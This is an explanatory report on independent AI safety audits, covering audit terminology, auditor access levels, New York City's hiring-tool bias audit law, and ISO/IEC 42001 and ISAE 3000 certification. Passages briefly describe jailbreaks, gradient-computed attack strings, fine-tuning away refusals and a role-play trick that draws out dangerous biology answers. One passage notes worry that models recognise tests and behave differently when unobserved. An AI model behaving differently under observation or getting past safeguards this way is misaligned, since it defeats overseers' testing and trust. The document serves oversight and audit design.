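# Open protocols and shared frameworks for independent AI safety audits

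## What an independent AI audit is and what a shared protocol has to settle

An independent AI safety audit is a check by outsiders on what an AI developer claims about the risks of its systems and the quality of its safeguards. The idea comes from older industries, where outside accountants examine a company's books and testing laboratories examine electrical goods. These outsiders inspect things the public cannot see and publish their conclusions for the public to use. AI has much less of this. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do most of the testing of their own models, summarise the results in documents called system cards, and invite outside testers in on terms that vary between engagements. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Rumman Chowdhury of the testing group Humane Intelligence complained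 that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators said there were still no common rules for how they work with the companies or what their reports must include.

A protocol would supply such rules. It is a written procedure that sets out the audit's criteria, the evidence the auditor needs, the steps to follow and what the auditor reports. A protocol is vendor-neutral if it works on any developer's system and no company audited under it controls it. Without a protocol, two auditors can both conclude that a model is safe after doing very different amounts of work, and a reader of their reports has no way to tell that the work differed.

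### Four checks on one claim

Suppose a developer says that its new model refuses dangerous biology requests, such as questions about how to make a virus spread more easily. Outsiders could do four things with that claim.

They could run an evaluation, which measures something. For example, testers might write 1,000 dangerous requests, send them to the model and count the refusals. They may also try jailbreaks, which are rewordings meant to get past the safeguards. The result is a number, such as 970 refusals, but the evaluation doesn't determine whether that is good enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation behind it.

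Verification is narrower, because it checks only whether a specific claim is true. If the system card reports a refusal rate of 99 per cent, a verifier obtains the developer's questions and logs, runs the test again, and checks that the tested model is the one customers received. The verifier may well confirm the figure, but that would not show that the questions were hard or that anyone who understood biology wrote them. Some claims also have too little substance to be worth verifying, such as Brundage and colleagues' example of a company that states only that it thought about safety before release.

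An audit adds criteria. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines an audit as gathering information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it meets specified requirements. The auditor must have those requirements before starting. For the biology claim, they might be a 99.5 per cent refusal rate on questions the developer has never seen, a named person who answers for the decision to release, and a deadline for fixing any jailbreak that users report. To check these, the auditor has to read records and talk to people as well as test the model. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as one in which third parties, with deep access to non-public information, both verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against standards. By "frontier" they mean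 general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They want audits to cover the whole company because a model that is never released to the public can still do harm, for instance if someone steals it.

The last step is certification, in which an outside body states in writing that the product or organisation meets the standard. The statement carries no legal guarantee, and the body that issued it can suspend or withdraw it. This ability to suspend or withdraw matters for AI because a certificate for the June version of a model is weak evidence about the version on sale in August. Accreditation is formal recognition that the certifier itself is competent and impartial. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, and it tells companies on its web page *Conformity assessment* to find an outside certification body.

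People in AI do not keep to these meanings. The ISO/IEC definition of an audit does not require an outsider, so a company can audit itself. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use "audit" for any structured evaluation of how well models and methods meet set goals. A headline that a model "passed an audit" could refer to a few days of trying to trick the model or to months of work inside the company.

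### Who counts as an outsider

The first party is the developer. ISO/IEC also include investors and any outside consultant who works on the developer's behalf and under its control. So if a developer hires a firm to test its model's refusals of biology requests, and directs the work, the result is first-party even though the firm is a separate company.

A second party has an interest as a user, such as a hospital group deciding whether to buy the model. The ISO/IEC examples of second parties include regulators who enforce consumer protection law, which doesn't match how people in AI use the term. At the 2024 workshop, for example, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI listed the company's partnerships with government AI safety institutes under third-party assessment.

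A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. Independence here means freedom from the developer's control, while impartiality means freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. An auditor can be independent without being impartial. For example, a firm outside the developer's control still has a reason to please the developer if it hopes to win next year's contract.

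### What the auditor can see

A language model consists of weights, the numbers it learned in training. As it processes a request, it computes intermediate values called activations. Gradients measure how its output would change if the input or the weights changed slightly. Casper and colleagues classify access by how much of the weights, activations and gradients the auditor gets, and add a separate category for information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

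| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows with the biology claim |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs, nothing more | Counting refusals; trying jailbreaks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Searching for jailbreaks by watching how close the model comes to answering |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Computing attacks directly; looking for virology knowledge inside the model; retraining it to see if the refusals survive |
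| Documents and staff ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, internal test results and other records; interviews | Learning what the developer's own tests found and who approved the release |

One argument against relying on black-box tests is that they can show that a failure exists but not that none does. If a tester draws 3,000 requests at random and the model refuses all of them, the true failure rate is below about one in a thousand, with 95 per cent confidence. But that holds only for requests drawn in the same way, and an attacker does not choose requests at random. Casper and colleagues make the general point that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

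Some failures are also very hard to find by typing prompts. An auditor with access to gradients can compute strings of text that look like gibberish to a person but break the safeguards, and a human tester would be unlikely ever to stumble on them. Researchers have also removed a model's refusals almost entirely by training it on a small number of harmful examples, which exposed dangerous knowledge the model already had. This matters if the weights leak, or if the developer sells customers the ability to retrain the model. A black-box tester also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter in front of it, but solving this problem can be simpler than granting white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a developer can switch off its filters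 for the tester, or supply a version of the model without refusals.

Casper and colleagues think white-box access could at least give stronger evidence that the dangerous knowledge is absent. Their example is flattery. If no classifier can predict from a model's internals whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could look for virology knowledge in the same way. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect and still being researched, so their argument about attacks and retraining is stronger.

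*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead emphasises the value of black-box access. It considers this the minimum for an informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system, works whatever the system's design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, since a minimum need not be enough. But the paper's claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice is now hard to defend. Evaluators worry that models recognise tests and behave differently in them, and Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe no one is watching.

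Auditors can learn things from documents and staff that no test of the model can show. Brundage and colleagues list such sources as board minutes, approval emails, records of computing use and interviews with the employees who run a process. An auditor checking the biology claim might learn more from an email thread in which an engineer objected to the release than from another thousand prompts.

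Developers mainly object that this access could lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can run white-box tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on the developer's premises under confidentiality agreements, as nuclear inspectors and financial auditors do. They admit that building an interface both flexible and secure enough is an unsolved research problem. Access has expanded slowly in practice. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators were still often limited to black-box access, although some had begun to see the model's written reasoning and to get more time.

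### How outside audits got started

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by people at Google, set out the first detailed procedure for auditing AI during development, to be carried out by a company's own employees. The paper observed that outside audits tended to come after release, when a system had already harmed people, and that outside auditors saw only outputs. Employees could look earlier and see more. The framework, SMACTR, has five stages. Auditors first scope the system's purpose and likely social effects, then map the people and components involved, then collect documents such as descriptions of the training data. Next they test the system for the failures they ranked as most serious. Finally they compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree with the engineers on a plan for fixing problems. In the paper's example,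 an imaginary tool for screening reports of child abuse, the last stage might lead the company to cancel the project before release, which a later audit could not do.

Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and that their work can become reputation management. The researchers meant internal audits to leave a trail of documents that outsiders could later use.

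Outsiders' early access to frontier models fell well short of an audit, as the evaluators themselves insisted. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, stated that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It called the work "informal pilots of what an audit might involve". METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to share its findings outside the companies and no formal expectation that they would affect release. With GPT-4, the testers could not retrain the model and never saw the final version, which had capabilities the earlier ones lacked. The arrangements have since changed. By September 2026, NPR reported, METR was publicly disclosing its work with non-public models and the resulting conflicts of interest. That year it also ran a pilot assessment at four companies.

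### Six questions for any protocol

METR's reasons for not using the word "audit" mostly concern the terms of engagement. A shared protocol has to settle these terms in advance by answering six questions.

1. Who writes the criteria? A developer that sets its own pass mark for refusals can set it where the model already stands. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors judge companies against law and industry best practice as well as their own policies, and choose their own measures.

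2. Who may audit? The biology test needs people who can tell a dangerous answer from a textbook one and who have no stake in the result. Somebody also has to decide who qualifies, which is the job of accreditation.

3. What may the auditors see? Whatever the answer, Casper and colleagues argue that the report must disclose it, because a reader cannot interpret a result without knowing the access behind it.

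4. When in development do they look? They could examine checkpoints (saved versions of a model from partway through training), the finished model before release, or the product on sale. Time is often very short. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release and got four, NPR reported, although a voluntary standard among evaluators, AEF-1, puts the time often necessary at 20 or more. A finding can also go stale within days or weeks as the developer changes the system.

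5. What may they publish? Some redaction, meaning the removal of confidential material, is reasonable in a report about biological weapons. The dispute is over who decides what comes out. Brundage and colleagues suggest a full report for the board, and in some cases for regulators, with a redacted or summarised version for the public.

6. Who pays? Refusing fees does not settle the matter. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but it does get free use of their products and access to unreleased models, and it has disclosed that these give it a reason to stay on cordial terms.

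### From proposal to completed audit

Announcements about AI audits differ greatly in how much has happened. Nobody has to follow a proposal, such as the AI Assurance Levels, four grades of confidence in an audit that Brundage and colleagues put forward in January 2026. A pledge is a company's public promise. On September 29, 2026, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The document is not a contract, and the steps in it are voluntary. A signed agreement binds a specific developer and assessor. Anthropic announced such an arrangement that same month, under which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic. A law can compel someone to obtain an audit, but only once it has taken effect, which may be later than when the legislature passes it. New York City's rule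 on bias audits of automated hiring tools is an early example of a law in force.

In a completed audit, an assessor has done the work and reached a conclusion against stated criteria. SecureBio's four days with Astra produced a completed evaluation, not a completed audit. The five degrees don't have to be reached in order. A law can be in force while few audits take place under it, and a company can submit to a thorough audit that no law requires.

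## New York City's hiring law: mandatory audits with a thin method

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, forbids employers to screen applicants with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. The law concerns race and sex discrimination in hiring, not the dangers that state laws on frontier developers address. It is useful here because researchers have counted the employers that posted audits, read the audits and interviewed the auditors, and the state's auditor has examined how well the city enforces the law.

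### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or make recommendations about candidates for jobs or promotions. The output must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its 2023 rules. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people.

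Suppose two firms buy the same résumé-scoring program. The firm that makes the score its most important factor needs an audit, but the firm that gives the score and an interview equal weight does not, even though the program scores applicants the same way at both.

The auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgement. The rules disqualify anyone who has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. They also disqualify anyone who, during the audit, works for or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor (the company that makes or sells the tool).

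Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the employment section of its website, with the audit's date, the source of the data, the results for each group and the date the employer began using the tool. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days in advance. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

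The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

The law sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit shows a large gap between groups can post the result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. Because the tool doesn't have to meet a requirement, a New York "bias audit" is closer to an evaluation than to an audit in the ISO/IEC sense.

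### Working out the impact ratio

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants the tool moves forward. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants in group A and 28 of 100 in group B, group B's impact ratio is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70.

US employment regulators have long used a benchmark of 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule. They generally regard a lower ratio as evidence that a selection method harms a group, though they call the benchmark a rule of thumb. The tool in this example falls short, and would have had to select 32 people from group B to reach 0.8. Local Law 144 doesn't mention the four-fifths rule, but it requires auditors to publish the ratio that the rule applies to.

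Suppose the tool also assessed 40 people who did not state their group, and selected 20 of them. The city's rules require the auditor to report the number of people with no stated group but leave them out of the calculation. The ratio with them included would depend on which groups they belonged to.

| Where the 40 unknown applicants belong | Group A's rate | Group B's rate | Group B's impact ratio |
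|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rules require | 40 of 100 (40%) | 28 of 100 (28%) | 0.70 |
| All in group B | 40 of 100 (40%) | 48 of 140 (34%) | 0.86 |
| All in group A | 60 of 140 (43%) | 28 of 100 (28%) | 0.65 |
| Half in each, with 10 selected from each half | 50 of 120 (42%) | 38 of 120 (32%) | 0.76 |

Missing data on race or sex can also turn a good result into a bad one. In an example in the city's own rules, a tool selects 95 of 226 Black men and 215 of 412 white men, so the selection rate for Black men is 0.806 times the rate for white men. The example also includes 250 people of unknown race or sex. If just two of them were Black men whom the tool rejected, the ratio would fall below 0.8.

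Some tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, then compares the shares as a ratio. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in each group score above the median, but the top 20 scores all belong to group A. The published ratio is 1.0, which indicates parity, yet an employer that interviews only the top 20 will interview no one from group B. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, which carries out audits under the law, so their own company has to use the measure they criticize.

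### Few employers posted an audit

In autumn 2023, about four months after the law took effect, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits as a job seeker might. Wright and colleagues assigned them 391 employers, drawn at random from a list consisting mostly of firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers checked the students' findings, and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

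Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample leans towards professional jobs, so the rate may differ for other jobs. It also includes employers from an earlier search for published audits, which probably raised the count.

The evidence doesn't show whether the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer with no audit that outsiders could find might not use such a tool, might use one in a way that falls outside the law's definition, or might have posted its audit somewhere hard to find. But it might also have never heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have paid for an audit and hidden the result. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart because they can't see how much weight the employer gives the tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null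 compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York, which may be the law's clearest effect in the study.

The results that employers posted looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below the 0.8 benchmark. But they may not be typical. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many of the tools on the market, if not most, fall below that benchmark. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

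Those clients had a reason to keep quiet, because a federal regulator or a rejected applicant can use a low ratio on a company's website as evidence in court, where the costs can be far higher than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad results. They learned of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but they don't know why.

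### What the published audits left out

A larger collection of audits makes it possible to judge the method separately from who complied. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no public register and some companies replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 known auditors.

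In 83 per cent of the audits, race or sex data was missing for some applicants. Several audits lacked it for more than half of them. To see how much the gaps could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest value each ratio could take if every unknown applicant belonged to the group in question. In the example above, group B's rate could be as low as 28 of 140, or 20 per cent, which gives a ratio of 0.50. On that assumption, the true value could be below 0.8 for 70 per cent of the published ratios.

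Gerchick and colleagues admit that the applicants whose race or sex is unknown are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent, though they doubt this assumption too. Neither figure measures how many tools discriminate, but even the lower one means that readers can't take a published ratio above 0.8 at face value.

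Even without any adjustment, 53 per cent of these audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with Wright and colleagues' nine out of 386, because one audit can report dozens of ratios, and a single low one is common even when most are high.

Auditors are supposed to use records of how the tool treated actual candidates, but the rules allow test data when there are too few records for a statistically significant result. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data. In some audits, the auditor invented applicants and scored them with a random number generator, so these audits didn't measure how the tool scores real people.

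The rules also let an employer rely on data pooled from several companies, provided the employer contributes its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling is sensible for small employers, which may have too few applicants to analyse. But employers set different cut-off scores, and a pooled result can hide an employer whose cut-off excludes a group. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to contain some of the same results. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

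An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Wright and colleagues found that a fifth of all ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. The exclusion has a statistical justification, since one person can change a small group's rate substantially. In one of the city's worked examples, 3 of 12 Asian women, or 25 per cent, score above the median, and one more would raise the rate to 33 per cent. Still, under the law, the smallest groups learn the least about how a tool treats them.

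Auditors applied the basic formula differently. An impact ratio divides a group's rate by the rate of the most selected group, so it cannot be higher than 1. Yet 54 per cent of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, generally because the auditor had chosen a different group for the comparison.

### Getting the data and staying independent

Some of these weaknesses come from what auditors could see. The rules do not specify what access an auditor gets. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules leave the auditor or a standards body to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023 to describe how this worked in practice.

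The law places duties only on the employer, but the vendor often holds the data. Auditors therefore had to persuade vendors to cooperate, though vendors had no legal duty to do so. One auditor called vendors "one of the biggest obstacles" to complying with the law, and others said that confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers kept them from getting data they needed. Some employers were reluctant too. One auditor described clients who collected no data on race or sex and concluded that their tools could not be biased.

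The rules forbid auditors to infer a person's race or sex, but interviewees said that auditors often did so from names when data was missing. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were men, because roughly half the US population is. One auditor said the guidance included so little on sampling that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor denied doing this, but readers of the published summary would have no way to check.

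The interviewees also disagreed about who counts as an independent auditor. Some employers had another department of the same company do the audit, which the final rules plainly exclude. Many interviewees audited companies they already had a relationship with, and several sold advice on fixing the problems they found. One argued that working closely with clients improved the clients' data and so allowed a better audit. Others thought an auditor should assess but not advise, and two refused to call themselves auditors for that reason. US law already forbids accountants from selling certain other services to companies whose books they audit. New York's rules bar anyone involved in developing a tool from auditing it, but they leave open whether advising a vendor on how to repair the tool counts as involvement, and how auditor pay affects independence.

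### Enforcement and the city's reply

Enforcement relied on complaints, but applicants who didn't know that a tool had assessed them had little basis for complaining. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published in 2024, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement actions a year later.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The law firm DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks. According to RiskTemplate's guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance,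 while the agency had found one. The null compliance problem applies to these potential breaches too, but the difference between 17 and one is too large for the law's wording alone to explain. A newsletter from DiNapoli's office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agency committed to adopting most of them, which means enforcing the existing rules better. Their post is on the blog of DCI Consulting, another firm that audits tools under the law. The city had changed the rules themselves before they took effect, in response to public comments, adding the bars on auditors with jobs or financial interests at the companies involved, the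 duty to report how many applicants were of unknown race or sex, and the 2 per cent exclusion.

Better enforcement would produce more audits, but unless the rules change, those audits could still use pooled data and leave out everyone whose group is unknown. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to publish the range of values each ratio could take given the missing data, and to measure gaps at the cut-off scores employers actually use. They also want laws to give auditors more access to the systems. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine items that every such audit should disclose, including the rule for dropping small groups. It argues that auditors have often already calculated the omitted figures, so publishing them would take no extra data collection.

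Neither change would settle which employers the law covers. Wright and colleagues would define a covered tool by what it does, so that any system that scores or ranks applicants needs an audit, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the score. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one, and a central register of audits. Gerchick and colleagues would go further by requiring employers to register an audit with the agency before they use the tool. An employer that used a covered tool without registering an audit would then be in breach, and the city would no longer have to guess why an employer has no audit page on its website.

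## General audit standards applied to AI: ISO/IEC 42001, ISAE 3000 and India's guidelines

New York's rules gave auditors a formula but didn't specify what data they could demand or whether they could also sell advice to the companies they audited. General audit standards are stronger on these points because accountants and certification bodies have spent decades working out who may audit, how to gather evidence and how to word a conclusion. Some of them now apply those rules to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI, while ISAE 3000 covers independent opinions on almost any claim outside a company's financial accounts. Neither sets a minimum level of safety for models. In November 2026, India's cybersecurity agency published guidelines specifically for auditing AI systems.

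### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for AI management systems. ISO (2025) defines such a system as the parts of an organisation that set policies and objectives for providing, developing or using AI, together with the processes for meeting them.

A company that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, and decide how to address both. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems. An annex lists controls, which are specific measures such as recording where training data came from or giving staff a way to report concerns. The company picks the controls that fit its risks and justifies leaving out the rest.

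The company sets most of its own targets. It must test its systems, for example, but the standard has no minimum refusal rate for dangerous biology requests. This is partly why a hospital, a bank and a frontier developer can all use the same standard.

### How a company gets certified

The procedure comes mostly from ISO/IEC 17021-1, a standard for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for AI.

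1. **Scope.** The company and the certifier agree on which products, sites and activities the certificate will cover. The certifier also works out how many days the audit needs. In the final draft of 42006 that ISO prepared, this calculation uses the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, with adjustments for other factors.

2. **Document review.** Auditors read the policy, the risk assessments and the list of controls, and judge whether the company is ready for the main audit.

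3. **Site audit.** Auditors interview staff and sample records to find out whether people do what the documents describe. They can do some of this remotely.

4. **Findings.** A major nonconformity is a failure that casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose. The company must correct it before it can get the certificate. For a minor one, an acceptable plan is enough.

5. **Certificate.** Someone at the certifier who did not take part in the audit makes the decision. A certificate normally lasts three years.

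6. **Surveillance audits.** The certifier returns at least once a year for a shorter audit, and carries out a fuller one before renewing the certificate. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate, or narrow its scope, if the company stops meeting the standard.

The certifier will tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, but it normally shares its findings only with the client. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on the certificate's scope. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an accredited certificate for its AI management system. Two months earlier, Amazon Web Services had announced a certificate covering four named services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. A certificate for such a service provides little evidence about how those developers trained their models.

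Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers might mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she benefits commercially when buyers care who provides it, but her warning also applies to her own industry's reports.

### Who checks the certifier

ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from selling their certification clients consulting on the management of AI, information security, data protection or risk. Certifiers may point out that something could be improved, but they may not recommend specific solutions. They also may not carry out a client's internal audits, and the standard expressly forbids relabelling those audits as an "inspection" or an "assessment" to avoid the rule.

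NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers. It reproduces general rules under which anyone who has consulted for a client on its management system cannot help audit that client. The recognised safeguard is a gap of at least two years after the consulting ends.

Other clauses require every member of the audit team to know about AI and the principles of auditing, and the team as a whole to cover the technical fields in the certificate's scope, such as language processing or fraud detection. The people who review the team's report and decide on the certificate need this knowledge too. The certifier must hold insurance or equivalent cover in proportion to its clients' revenue, which could be a large sum if those clients include frontier developers. It must also examine its sources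 of income and show that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality, though clients can still pay for their own certification.

Accreditors such as NABCB check all this. The certifier fills in NABCB's checklist by naming the internal document that meets each clause. NABCB's assessors then read those documents, mark each clause as met or not met, and write comments for the certifier to answer. Accreditors generally also visit the certifier's offices and watch its auditors at work, because a certifier can easily write an impartiality policy without following it.

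A certifier can legally operate without accreditation. BSI, the UK's national standards body, promoted ISO/IEC 42006 as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI has a stake in the standard, since it publishes it in Britain and sells certification to ISO/IEC 42001. Before 42006 came out, BSI had already certified KPMG Australia, and Anthropic and Amazon had announced their certificates. Those first audits therefore followed the general rules for certifiers, without the AI-specific additions.

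No audited company controls either ISO text. Experts, who can include employees of AI companies, take part in drafting through their national standards bodies. The finished standards are less open because ISO charges for them. The 31-page 42006 is 159 Swiss francs, and it depends on other standards that ISO sells separately, including 42001 and 17021-1. NABCB's checklist quotes many of the clauses in full, so people can read those without paying.

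### How a certified company can have an unsafe model

Suppose a developer lists biological misuse among its risks and sets its own target that every new model must refuse at least 95 per cent of 200 dangerous questions written by its staff. A named manager runs the test before each release and signs the result. The certifier's auditors check the records for the last three releases. The manager ran the test each time, and the models refused 96, 97 and 98 per cent of the questions. They find nothing wrong, and the company gets its certificate.

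However, all 200 questions are direct requests. When a user asks the newest model to answer as a scientist in a novel, it gives the dangerous answer half the time. The auditors didn't discover this because their job was to examine the company's process, and they had no duty to attack the model themselves.

An alert auditor might have asked why the test included no jailbreaks, since the standard expects a company's measurement methods to produce valid results. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the audit team to be able to trace signs of a seriously harmful incident back to the part of the management system responsible. So if the company had a record of the novel trick causing harm, the auditors should have followed it up, but they would be much less likely to find a trick that nobody had reported.

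Brown (2026) makes the same point about hiring in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*. A company can have excellent governance documents and still use a model that produces biased results, and a management audit will not catch it. Shea Brown works at BABL AI, an audit firm that sells assessments of individual AI systems, so he benefits if companies decide that certification isn't enough. His argument is still correct, because ISO/IEC 42001 certifies the management system and does not assess how any one model performs.

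Defenders of certification can accept the example and reply that the certificate was never meant to prevent it. While a test describes one model at one time, a management audit examines what happens when a test fails, including who hears about it and whether that person can stop the release. In the example, a user who reports the novel trick should reach someone whose job is to deal with it. The company should then fix the model and add similar questions to its test, and the certifier can check this at the next surveillance audit. A company with no such process might do very well on an outsider's test and then release an untested update. Brown himself calls management audits "incredibly valuable" and wants companies to have both kinds. ISO also allows for using both, since a scheme for certifying AI products can reuse the management certificate to avoid repeating checks.

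This reply works well for failures that a company can learn from, such as a chatbot giving wrong refund advice. It is less persuasive for biological weapons, where the first serious failure could be catastrophic and correcting the process afterwards would be too late.

### ISAE 3000 and an opinion on one claim

ISAE 3000 is the accounting profession's international standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. Assurance means an independent opinion, based on evidence, that other people can rely on. The standard starts from a claim rather than from how a company is managed. It separates five roles, which might be assigned as follows if a developer claims that its model refuses dangerous biology requests.

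| Role | What they do | Who it might be |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Answers for the thing under examination | The developer |
| Measurer or evaluator | Measures it against the criteria | The developer's safety team, or a testing laboratory |
| Engaging party | Commissions the work | The developer, or a regulator |
| Practitioner | Gathers evidence and gives the opinion | An independent audit firm |
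| Intended users | Rely on the report | Customers, insurers or a regulator |

A developer can own the model, run the test and commission the audit, but it cannot also be the practitioner, who must be independent of the responsible party. The practitioner may check someone else's measurements, which is called an attestation engagement, or do the measuring, which is called a direct engagement. ISAE 3000 requires auditors to accept the work only if they expect to get the evidence they need, but it gives them no right of access. If the developer refuses to show its test logs, the auditor may have to decline or qualify the opinion.

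The standard also has two levels of assurance. Suppose the developer reports that its model refused 99.2 per cent of 1,000 dangerous requests. For limited assurance, the auditor might interview the people who ran the test and compare the published figure with their logs. The auditor words the conclusion negatively: nothing came to their attention to suggest that the figure is materially wrong, meaning wrong by enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on it.

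Reasonable assurance takes more work. Besides rerunning the test, the auditor might reread a sample of answers to check whether the developer counted evasive but helpful ones as refusals. The auditor then gives a positive opinion, though not a guarantee, that the figure is correct in all material respects. A casual reader could easily take this to mean the same as "nothing came to our attention", a conclusion that may follow from a fairly brief check.

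To judge whether a correct figure is good enough, the auditor needs criteria, which ISAE 3000 requires to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The model is safe for biology" fails immediately, because two auditors could read it in different ways. "The model refuses at least 99 per cent of dangerous biology requests" is better, but the auditor still has to ask some awkward questions:

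- Do the requests resemble what a capable attacker would ask, or could a student find the answers in a textbook?
- Do they include jailbreaks and languages other than English?
- Would two biologists agree on which answers are dangerous?
- Did the developer choose requests it already knew the model would refuse?

ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to assess whether the criteria are suitable, but it does not provide biology questions or a pass mark. Two audit firms could therefore follow it faithfully and reach opposite opinions on the same model. One could use direct questions, find a 99.4 per cent refusal rate and give a favourable opinion, while the other could add jailbreaks, find a rate of 91 per cent and give an unfavourable one. Both reports would have to identify the criteria, so a careful reader could see why the firms disagreed.

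The EU's Digital Services Act already requires similar independent audits of very large online platforms, including the algorithms that recommend and moderate content. According to Brown, the European Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. He says the large accounting firms could check whether a platform had a risk process and followed its own policies, but struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved. There were few criteria for this, so each firm had to write its own from the wording of the law. Brown considers the framework a success that lacked only content. He is an interested party, since BABL AI had lobbied for the Commission's approach, but an auditor checking the biology claim would have the same trouble he describes.

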